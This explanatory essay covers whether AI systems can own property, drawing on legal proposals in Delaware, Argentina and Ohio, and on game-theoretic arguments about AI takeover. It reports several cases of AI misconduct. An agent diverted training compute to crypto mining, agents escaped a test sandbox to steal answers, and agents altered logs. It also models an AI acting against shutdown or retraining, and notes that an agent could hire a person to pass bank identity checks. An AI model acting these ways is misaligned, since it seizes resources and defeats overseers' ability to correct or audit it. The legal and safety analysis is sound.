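The best-known AI with a fortune is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand artist and researcher, set it up in 2024. That July the American investor Marc Andreessen, who had been exchanging messages with it, gave it $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions.

Much more came from strangers. In October 2024 an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a crude internet joke that recurred in Truth Terminal's posts. The bot promoted it enthusiastically, and the price soared. At one point all GOAT coins together were nominally worth over a billion dollars. People had sent some of the coins to a wallet set up for the bot, and newspapers called Truth Terminal a millionaire. Such valuations multiply the number of coins by the latest price, but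 selling all the coins in the wallet would lower that price.

Ayrey controlled the money because he held the keys to the wallet. The bot could ask for things and influence the price of its coins through its posts, but it couldn't make a payment without him. The bot can't have received legal title to the money either, because a gift can only pass to someone capable of owning it. Title presumably went to Ayrey, or to whatever entity he arranged to hold the money.

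Truth Terminal's strongest claim to the money concerns who benefits from it. Andreessen and the other donors seem to have meant the money for the bot's own projects, and Ayrey has treated it that way. He announced plans for a foundation to look after the bot's assets. But if he had spent everything on himself, the bot could not have sued him, though some of the donors perhaps could have.

Truth Terminal shows that an AI can attract a large amount of money without any business skill, as long as a person is willing to hold it. It made a fortune because people found it funny and wanted to speculate, and someone else kept the money safe. The case therefore gives little evidence about whether an AI can understand money.

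### Manfred

ClawBank says that its AI agent Manfred formed a company in Ohio in May 2026. If so, the company could legally own money, which an AI agent itself can't.

Ohio's register could support only part of that claim. To form a limited liability company there, someone files a short document with the secretary of state that gives the company's name and an agent to receive lawsuits and official letters. The agent has to be a resident of the state or a business. The filing doesn't have to name the company's owners, and the office doesn't check whether a person or a program filled in the form.

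An entry in the register would therefore be good evidence that the company exists and of when it was formed. It would not show whether Manfred did the work without help, whether Manfred controls the company's bank account, or who owns the company. Those parts of the story rely on the account of ClawBank, which has a commercial interest in making its agent sound independent. The company's internal agreement would be better evidence because it normally names the owners, as would its application for a federal tax number, which must name a responsible person.

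Even if Manfred did everything ClawBank says, completing the form to create a company doesn't by itself make someone its owner. Accountants and lawyers regularly form companies for clients without owning them. Whether some arrangement of companies could give an AI something close to legal ownership is a question of law.

### Money and computing power that nobody offered

Claudius, Truth Terminal and Bottleneck Labs' agents all had money because someone gave it to them. People who worry about instrumental resource acquisition fear that an AI would acquire resources without being asked.

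The closest example so far comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose researchers were training an agent called ROME to do programming tasks. During training, security systems flagged suspicious activity on the company's servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary fault or an outside attack, but found that the activity coincided with periods when the agent was running code. Among other things, the agent had diverted computing power from its own training to mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a network that pays in new coins. Its instructions did not include this, and the researchers considered it a side effect of reinforcement learning.

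The agent seized a rival resource, because the processors couldn't train the model and mine coins at the same time. It also turned computing power into coins that could buy other things. But the researchers did not report how much the agent mined or who could spend the coins, so it is impossible to tell whether the agent was mining to get money for some purpose or had stumbled on a familiar use for a powerful computer. Mining software is common, and models encounter plenty of it in their training data. The case shows that training can produce resource-gathering that nobody requested, but it is much weaker evidence of a plan to build up funds.

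Bottleneck Labs gives a clear 2026 report of agents trying to collect money from people who had not agreed to pay, though people had instructed the agents to make money. In other serious incidents, agents had different aims. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a better score. soniafpearson describes this as stealing the answers to the test.

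In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether models could get money and computing power if they tried. This was one of four parts of RepliBench, a set of tests that covers the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running without permission. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each, and on 9 of the 20 with the hardest version of the tasks.

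Models could already rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks at banks and other financial firms. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but were improving quickly. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that lost money selling metal cubes, so these results are best read as a minimum for what today's models can do. The models were assigned these tasks, so the results don't show that a model would try them unprompted.

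Identity checks may not stop a capable agent for long. soniafpearson points out that an agent with some money could pay a person to open an account for it. That person would own the money in the account and could legally keep it unless the law gave the agent, or someone acting for it, a claim to it.

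## Whether the law lets an AI own property

No country's law generally treats an AI system as a legal person, which is a human or an entity, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The law treats an AI as software, which somebody owns or has a licence to use. Anything the AI buys belongs to the person or company it was buying for, who also has to pay for it. If an AI pays a person to open a bank account, that person owns the money in the account.

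American law doesn't require that person to know about the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can make a contract that binds the people or companies using them, even if no human has looked at the terms.

Air Canada tried to escape this kind of responsibility in a dispute a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

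What an AI produces doesn't always go to its owner. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler said that his AI system DABUS had invented a food container and a flashing light, and he applied for British patents as the system's owner. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023, so nobody got the patents. It held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law and that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to the patents.

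Legislatures could change the rule. They have already made companies legal persons, and New Zealand has done the same for a river, though humans act on its behalf. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission never proposed such a law. Most later proposals would let an AI run a company without making the AI itself a legal person.

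### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law might already allow an AI to run a company that nobody owns. He used the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, known as members, run it under a private contract called an operating agreement. The LLC owns its property and owes its debts, so members normally lose only what they put in. Bayern's method has four steps:

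1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. She transfers money, computers and any rights in the software to the LLC.
4. She resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The AI still has no legal title to anything, because title belongs to the LLC. But no member can take out the profits, dismiss the AI or rewrite the agreement. The LLC does as the AI decides, so if the AI spends the profits on its own computing power, it both controls the money and benefits from it.

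The last step is doubtful because, under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern pointed out that an operating agreement can override most of the act's rules, and that the 90-day rule isn't on the act's list of exceptions. He also suggested forming two LLCs and making each the only member of the other, so that both would have a member but no human would own either.

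The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that this reading contradicts what legislators plainly intended and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method could work. This alarmed him because such an entity could commit crimes with no human for the police to arrest. He doubted that states would close the gap, since they compete for the fees that companies pay.

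An essay in *Science* in 2023 argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. John Nay, who co-wrote the essay, repeats the point in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). But the lack of a clear prohibition is much weaker than permission. No court is known to have upheld a memberless company run by an AI, and a bank that asks who owns its corporate customers might refuse it an account.

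### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026. According to CNA, a Singapore news channel, he said companies could run without human employees, and AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". His government had sent the bill to Congress on 29 May as part of a complete rewrite of company law, according to La Nación's *Para Sturzenegger, la Argentina “tiene una oportunidad de ponerse delante del mundo”* (2026).

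According to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, the bill originally defined an "automated company" as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for ordinary operations. The company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would use its own assets to pay for any harm its AI systems caused.

Under the bill, the AI would own nothing. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company would hold the rights, duties and assets, and that a program such as ChatGPT would not become a legal person. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators that an automated company was a type of ordinary share company with all the usual obligations, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa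 de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). He said the only difference was that software or robots would carry out its operations.

Accounts of the original bill disagree about who would be in charge. CNA reports that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. According to iProfesional, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the bill would have allowed AI agents to sit on company boards in place of people.

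The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which run partly on blockchain software and let members vote with digital tokens. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a DAO would need a human to sign for it and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would have to identify all its ultimate beneficiaries. Stanciuc describes human shareholders as optional in a non-human corporation, which is hard to reconcile with Sturzenegger's account of the automated company as an ordinary share company.

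The government changed course in August because allied senators were reluctant to support the bill. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, promised to make someone clearly responsible for each automated company. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* quotes her as wanting at least one "persona jurídica" (a legal entity such as a company) with enough expertise on the management body. Under that wording, another company could fill the role. But Bullrich also promised "physical, human" control, and El Cronista reports that the new text will require identifiable humans.

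On 20 October, Sturzenegger said that operation would be autonomous under human supervision, and that Congress had reached a consensus on this. iProfesional describes the bill as still under debate and open to change. The current proposal is much more conventional than Milei's announcement. A company would own its property in the usual way, use software for much of its work, and have someone accountable for it.

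The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan in the *Financial Times*. According to La Nación, he argued that AI corporations could become experts in exploiting legal loopholes and moving to whichever country regulated them least. They would also be hard to deter from crime if breaking the law helped them survive, because the threat of prison, which deters human executives, would not deter an AI.

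Milei has defended his approach in the same newspaper, citing freedom and the danger of excessive preventive regulation. Sturzenegger says the government will regulate if a problem appears. This argument is about when to regulate and doesn't address Harari's point about punishment. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the companies registry, came closer to addressing it when he told senators that a DAO's protocol won't commit a crime unless someone programs it to. That is reasonable for fixed software, but a trained AI agent can do things nobody programmed it to do, as Alibaba's agent did when it mined cryptocurrency.

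Human supervision is a better answer to Harari, because a court can fine or imprison a supervisor. It works only if the supervisor has a legal duty to prevent harm and can keep up with what the agents do. Harari's argument is also weaker than it seems, because companies can't go to prison either. The law deters companies partly by taking their money, and Arbel and colleagues expect that to influence AI agents too, though nobody has tried it on a company run by an AI.

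### What a Delaware AI company could own

Delaware's proposal is much more detailed. The state is the legal home of more than 2 million companies, including about two thirds of the 500 largest in the United States, so other states pay attention to its company law. Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, announced the plan in July 2026. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from the Delaware House of Representatives dated 2 June, sets out the rules.

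The draft would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, which could own land, money, patents, shares and almost anything else that an ordinary company can. An AIC could enter any lawful business except banking. It could do whatever was necessary or convenient for its business, within the limits of a written statement of purpose.

An AI agent would manage the AIC but own no part of it. Every AIC would have exactly one member, who would choose the agent and could change its training, take profits out, or dissolve the AIC at any time and keep what was left after paying creditors. The agent could also decide to pay profits to the member, but the draft gives it no share of them.

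The draft blocks Bayern's method, because an AIC with no member dissolves. It also bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, so two AICs couldn't own each other directly. It doesn't cover a longer chain, in which an AIC owns an ordinary LLC that owns another AIC.

Under the draft bill, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If a customer refused to pay, the agent could send reminders, but it would need the member to take the customer to court. Public descriptions of the plan exaggerate the agent's powers here. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction, and John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that agents could file lawsuits.

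### How Delaware would supervise it

AICs would at first exist only in a regulatory sandbox, in which a government lets selected firms try something new under supervision. A committee would decide which firms to admit. Its ten voting members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice and the head of the state's AI commission, or their delegates. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months.

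Only a company or other entity formed in Delaware could apply, so an individual would have to set one up first. The applicant would have to explain the risks to the public, show that it had enough capital, and swear that it was technically able to shut down its AI agent. It could ask the committee to waive particular state rules, but not criminal or consumer-protection law.

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member was, that the state did not endorse it, when the test would end, and where to complain. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action. If the secretary of state had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, she could suspend the test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. The participant could appeal to the committee but could not ask a court to review the committee's decision.

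Outsiders would see little of this, because the bill would exempt many records from the state's freedom of information law, as Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the last test had ended.

Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of the plan, describes an additional safeguard in which each agent would contain coded limits and check every action against them before taking it. The June draft does not include it. Fasken also reports a concern about the records, because AI agents have manipulated logs in recent security incidents. An agent that could alter its own record could hide what it had done, so the record would need to be kept where the agent could not change it.

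### Who would pay for an AIC's mistakes

Many legal claims depend on what someone knew or intended, and those tests are hard to apply to software. The draft would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can work out, and that it intends its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. A customer misled by an agent could therefore sue without first settling whether an AI can have intentions.

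The AIC would owe the damages, and its member normally would not. To keep that protection, the AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized" at the time of the harmful act. It would have to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its business. Its assets would also have to satisfy two tests:

assets > liabilities + minimum capital, and cash ≥ minimum capital.

The secretary of state would set the minimum. If it were $100,000, an AIC that owed $400,000 would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or its equivalent. Even then, the member would be liable if she used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if she should have known that it was doing business outside its stated purpose.

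The draft is unclear about whether the member must cover harm that exceeds the AIC's assets. Suppose an AIC with $1 million and no debts causes $5 million in harm. The victims can take the $1 million. The member must also keep the AIC's assets above its debts plus a required minimum, adding capital if necessary, and creditors can enforce that duty. If the minimum is $100,000, the AIC would need more than $5.1 million, so the victims could demand about $4.1 million from the member. But the draft also protects a member from having to contribute to the AIC's debts simply because she is its member. A court would have to decide which rule prevails.

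This is a serious defect because, as Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware, protection from liability is the reason a company would take part. The law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether the AIC would protect its owner (Jenkins 2026). Even if courts held members liable, victims might not be fully compensated, because a member could be an LLC with few assets. The draft requires proof of the member's capital at application but sets no continuing minimum.

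Most critics think the protection is too generous. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, says the proposal has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents. According to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, Comer feared that the AIC could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

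Supporters argue that AI agents are already trading, and that without a legal home in the United States they will move abroad or onto anonymous networks. Critics reply that people can already use AI through ordinary companies. The University of Pennsylvania law professor David Hoffman called the idea a solution in search of a problem. The critics are largely right about ownership, because an ordinary LLC can already hold the property that an AI manages. The AIC mainly adds the public warning, the supervision and rules specifically for harm done by an AI.

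The people promoting the plan also have an interest in it. Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the scheme announced it jointly with the founder of the firm building it. Taxes and fees from companies provide about a third of Delaware's revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez told a state meeting that a new type of company would be a huge benefit.

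No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026, according to Quinn. Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027. The bill would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house because it would create a tax.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Some states, by contrast, have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's House Bill 249, which took effect in May 2024, prohibits government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The ban also covers land, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and all three laws are in force.

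As the lists suggest, these laws were partly a response to campaigns for the rights of nature. In Utah, some campaigners wanted legal personhood for the Great Salt Lake. The laws prevent an AI from holding title in its own name, but they don't stop it from running a company, because the company is the legal person. American states also normally let the state where a company was formed decide how it is run. A Delaware AIC could therefore probably own a warehouse in Idaho, even though the AI running the company could not.

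Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican representative, introduced it in September 2025. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. An AI could not legally own, control or hold title to property, including land, patents, bank accounts and digital assets. The people or organisations responsible for an AI would own anything it produced or managed, and would be responsible for harm it caused. Courts could hold a parent company liable if it had used an underfunded subsidiary to avoid paying.

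The bill would also prohibit an AI from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. That would rule out both Bayern's company and an AIC formed in Ohio, and prevent an agent such as Manfred from managing the Ohio company it is said to have formed. A shopping agent could presumably still spend its owner's budget, because the bill covers an AI's legal status and not its access to accounts.

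Ohio's House Bill 469 went to the House technology committee in October 2025. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by 31 December 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends. Legislators in other states, including Missouri, have introduced similar bills.

A ban on AI owning property makes it clear whom to sue if the AI's owner can be found. But it can't stop an AI from controlling a cryptocurrency wallet, and a law that assigns an AI's property to its owner is hard to apply when nobody knows who the owner is.

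### The peculium

Legal scholars have also looked to ancient Rome, where slaves could run businesses even though they could not own property. A master could give a slave a fund, called the peculium, to trade with. The slave managed the money, often making his own decisions, but the master still owned it. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor at the University of Turin, suggested a "digital peculium" for AI systems in *The Laws of Robots* (2013).

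Creditors could sue the master for the slave's business debts, but normally only up to the value of the slave's fund, the peculium, minus anything the slave owed him. Suppose an owner sets aside $10,000 for an AI that owes her $2,000, and the AI runs up debts of $15,000 to suppliers. Under the Roman rule, the suppliers could recover $8,000, or more if the owner had authorised the deals or profited from them.

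This design works without making the AI a legal person. Suppliers can protect themselves if they know how large the fund is, which a public register could show. The design gives less protection to people who never chose to deal with the AI, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

If a slave stole or caused damage, a different Roman rule required the master to compensate the victim or hand over the slave. Handing over an AI would usually be poor compensation, because its owner could keep a copy. Many Roman slaves had a reason to look after the fund, because they hoped to buy their freedom with it. Whether an AI would have a similar reason depends on its goals.

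### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Humans would own it, as in Delaware's proposal, and AIs would run it.

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp mainly to solve a problem of identity. Courts need to connect each action by an AI with a human who can answer for it, and a registered company with known owners would let them do that. When humans can't fully control their agents, courts also need to tell one agent from another, which is hard if an AI can make seventeen copies of itself, as in their story about the internet connection. An A-corp would give the court a single lasting entity whose property it could take, however many copies were involved.

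They expect the AIs to do some of the sorting themselves. An AI that shared control of an A-corp with an AI that had different goals would risk losing money and computing power to it, so it would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Over time, each A-corp would act like a single agent with stable goals, and the law could influence it through fines and lawsuits.

That part of the argument is speculative because it depends on AIs being able to tell which other AIs share their goals, and on their caring about keeping resources for later. Zhang and Shang's agents behaved differently when credits mattered, but the agents in each world were identical. The human connection is better supported because companies already work that way, though an owner can hide behind a chain of companies unless the register requires a person's name.

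### Property with no traceable owner

An AI may control property whose owner nobody can find. For example, an anonymous programmer might give an agent a wallet and then die, leaving the agent to go on selling its services and renting computers. Legal scholars, including Frank Fagan, have considered property held by such an AI.

Under ordinary property law, the coins still belong to the missing programmer, not to the AI, and after his death they belong to his heirs, even if they have never heard of the wallet. If an exchange held the coins, American states would require it to hand them over as unclaimed property, typically after three to five years without contact from the owner, but nobody can give that order when the only holder is a program.

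If the programmer had deliberately abandoned the coins, the first person to take possession of them could generally become their owner. An AI can't, because it isn't a person. Someone who broke into the agent's computer and copied the key might therefore claim to own the coins, which would reward people for breaking in.

People harmed by the agent would have nobody to sue, though courts can sometimes act against property directly. In 2020 the US government sued "approximately 69,370 Bitcoin" connected with the online drug market Silk Road. But the government already controlled those coins, and a judgment against a wallet is hard to enforce without the key.

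Recognising the AI as the owner would give its victims a defendant and settle who could spend the money. It would also let the agent enforce its own contracts and accumulate wealth with no human owner to share in it. A narrower rule could let courts seize such property and appoint a person to manage it, pay the victims and look for heirs. Either approach would still require a way to get the key, such as an order to the company whose computers the agent runs on.

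### Zucca's objection: cheap copies and shared defects

Delaware's AIC and the A-corp both rely on a company having enough money to pay for the harm its AI does. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argued in November 2026 that this protection can easily fail. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) outlines his argument.

Zucca starts from the premise that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many. Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents and has to hold $50,000 in capital for each, or $5 million in all. If one agent causes $3 million in harm, the company can pay. If the owner puts each agent in its own company, the total capital is the same, but the victims can recover only $50,000. Even with five agents in each company, the victims can recover only $250,000, so the owner still avoids more than 90% of the loss.

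Keeping all the agents in one company doesn't solve the other problem Zucca raises, that many agents may run on the same model. Pooling works when accidents are independent, because most agents are doing well when one does badly. A single defect in the model could make them all fail together. If each of the 100 agents caused $3 million in harm, the total would be $300 million, and the $5 million would cover less than 2% of it.

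The company that developed the model is best placed to prevent such a defect, but Zucca argues that developers bear only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. He compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. The AI developer also passes on the risk, but to victims who had no chance to set a price for it. Securitisation rules make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model couldn't pay.

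Larger capital requirements may not give anyone a reason to prevent rare disasters. European insurance rules require enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability, which leaves out anything less likely than once in 200 years. Suppose a shared defect has a 1 in 300 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If a company met the standard without counting the defect, fixing it would not reduce the capital the company had to hold, so the rule would give the company no reason to pay for the fix.

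Zucca proposes adding together the liability of all entities under common control, and making developers pay for defects in their models and hold capital to cover those payments. The Delaware draft includes neither measure. Its sandbox would limit the problem for now, because a committee has to approve every test, but Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to eventually move the AIC into the state's ordinary law. If forming an AIC then became as easy as forming an LLC, Zucca's objection would apply in full.

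### Who owns, controls and pays

| Design | Who holds title | Who controls the property | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | The human or company using the AI | The owner, and the AI within the access it has | Usually the user, sometimes the developer |
| Bayern's memberless company | The company | The AI | The company, up to its assets |
| Argentina's automated company | The company | AI agents, under human supervision in the revised plan | The company; the supervisor's share is unsettled |
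| Delaware's AIC | The AIC | The AI agent, though the member can dissolve the AIC | The AIC, and the member in some cases |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 | The people or organisations responsible for the AI | The same people or organisations | The owner or user, sometimes the developer |
| Digital peculium | The AI's owner | The AI, within the fund | For contract debts, the owner up to the value of the fund; for other harm, the Roman rule fits poorly |
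| Algorithmic corporation | The A-corp, which humans own | AIs | The A-corp, up to its assets |
| AI with no traceable owner | The missing owner or the heirs | The AI | Nobody, unless a court can seize the property |
| Zucca's reforms | The AI entity | The AI | All entities under common control, and the developer for defects in its model |

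## Would property rights for AI reduce conflict?

In the A-corp, people would own the company and the AI would only run it. Two of its three designers, Salib and Goldstein, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) and propose letting AIs own property themselves. They argue that this would make people safer, whether or not AIs deserve rights for their own sake, because an AI that gains from trade would lose those gains by starting a war.

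Salib and Goldstein have in mind AIs that make long-term plans, have goals that differ from people's, and are roughly as capable as people, within a wide range. People can switch off weaker systems. A system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself would have no reason to bargain, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain it.

### Why each side does best by attacking

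Under current law, a company that owns an AI can delete or retrain it at will. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company would gain by switching, and the police and courts would support it if the AI resisted. But the AI can't achieve its goal if it is deleted, so it has a reason to act before the company does. Salib and Goldstein therefore count shutdown and retraining as attacks by people, even though they are nonviolent.

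They model people and AIs as two players who each choose once, with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers in this example are invented, based on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes what the other side had, that fighting destroys wealth, and that attacking is better than only defending. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The same payoffs apply to people, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which is known as a prisoner's dilemma.

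Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear. A right not to be deleted might help, but people would have to give something up to provide it. Suppose people make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if the payoff from a surprise attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AI 1,000 leaves people with 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving it alone, so no division works for both. The AI would also know that people would be tempted to withdraw the right later.

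### What contracts change

Trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it. Suppose some goods are worth 1 to the seller and 6 to a buyer who pays 3. The seller ends up with 3 instead of 1, and the buyer gains 3. Without courts, the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, so a sensible seller refuses to deal. A contract that a court will enforce removes the buyer's incentive to cheat. With contract rights, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. Today its owner could cancel the deal or keep the proceeds.

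People and AIs couldn't protect themselves with a contract not to go to war, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make many small deals. If each side gains 3 from every deal, each gains 5,001 from 1,667 deals, slightly more than an attacker would gain from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then do better by trading.

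Contract rights are of little use to an AI without property rights and tort rights. If it had no property rights, someone could take whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused. The merchants' creditors couldn't recover their loans, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Tort rights would let an AI sue for harm. Otherwise a person could demand free work in return for not smashing its computers.

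Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves, or keep their activities private. Any of these could let an AI become much stronger before people could react.

### How much trade would be enough

The figure of 1,667 deals treats a deal in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean more deals, but it can also mean that no number is enough. If trade brings a side G a year, and each year counts for a fraction f less than the year before, all its future trade is worth

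G / f.

With the discount rate f at 5%, trade has to bring in at least 250 a year, or 84 deals, to match a prize of 5,000. One deal a year would be worth only 60, even if it continued forever. A yearly chance that trade will end, perhaps because the AI no longer needs people, raises f just as impatience does. If f rises to 15%, trade has to bring in 750 a year.

The model also fixes the prize at 5,000, however rich trade makes the two sides. In reality, a long and profitable peace would leave more to seize. Trade would keep an AI peaceful only if the value of future trade remained greater than the wealth the AI could seize.

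Even when trade pays better than attack, each side still does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Let V be the value of all future trade to each side, and p the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is worth pV on average, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better when

p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

If V is 6,000, each side has to think the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If V is 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Giving up work they could have had for nothing would be a credible sign that people meant to trade.

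Above all, the argument assumes that each side will continue to have something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein accept that if people had only resources to sell, trade would protect them only until the AI had bought what it wanted. After that, people's safety would depend on the value of their work. In one of their examples, an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers pays people to maintain its servers so that it can spend all its computing power on primes. This is the argument from comparative advantage again, and Salib and Goldstein, like Smith, accept that it fails if the AI is short of energy.

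Historical evidence partly supports the idea that trade prevents violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. None of these cases involves a group whose work had become worthless to the other side.

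War would destroy resources, which gives both sides a separate reason to settle. If it would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting and would prefer any settlement that gave it more. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war, and people only 8%. Both sides could then agree to a settlement that left people with 10%. To make war more damaging to the AI, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. People could manage without such chips much more easily than an AI could.

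### Assadi's argument from insecurity

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to avoid assuming that people have anything to sell. He argues that AIs with property would respect human property even if people did no work and lived entirely on rents and dividends. Assadi is chief of staff at the automation company Mechanize.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and Alaska couldn't stop them by force. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would then worry about being next. People would work and invest less, so even the states that took the property would find less to buy.

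He supports this with the Bolsheviks' confiscation of land and industry after the Russian Revolution. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people who were using it to produce things, and taking it from owners who do nothing might do much less damage.

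Assadi imagines a future with many kinds of AI, some much more capable than others. If the most capable ones robbed people for being useless, the weaker ones could expect to be robbed too once newer models had made them obsolete, so they might refuse to work for the same pay or stop investing. He argues that even a paperclip maximiser might do better by working, saving and buying paperclips than by joining a risky revolution.

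A simple calculation shows when this fear would be strong enough. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, and AIs seize it and share it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the seizure also creates a probability q that the AI will later lose everything, then on average it ends up worse off when

q > h.

If people own 1% of all wealth, an added risk of just over 1% that the AIs later lose everything is enough to deter them from seizing it, but if people own 90%, the added risk would have to be more than 90%. The calculation leaves out damage to the economy, and including it would strengthen Assadi's case. Even so, the AIs' fear of being robbed next protects people best when they own very little, and worst in the early years, when they own almost everything. In those years people would have to rely on AIs being too weak to rob them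 or still needing their work.

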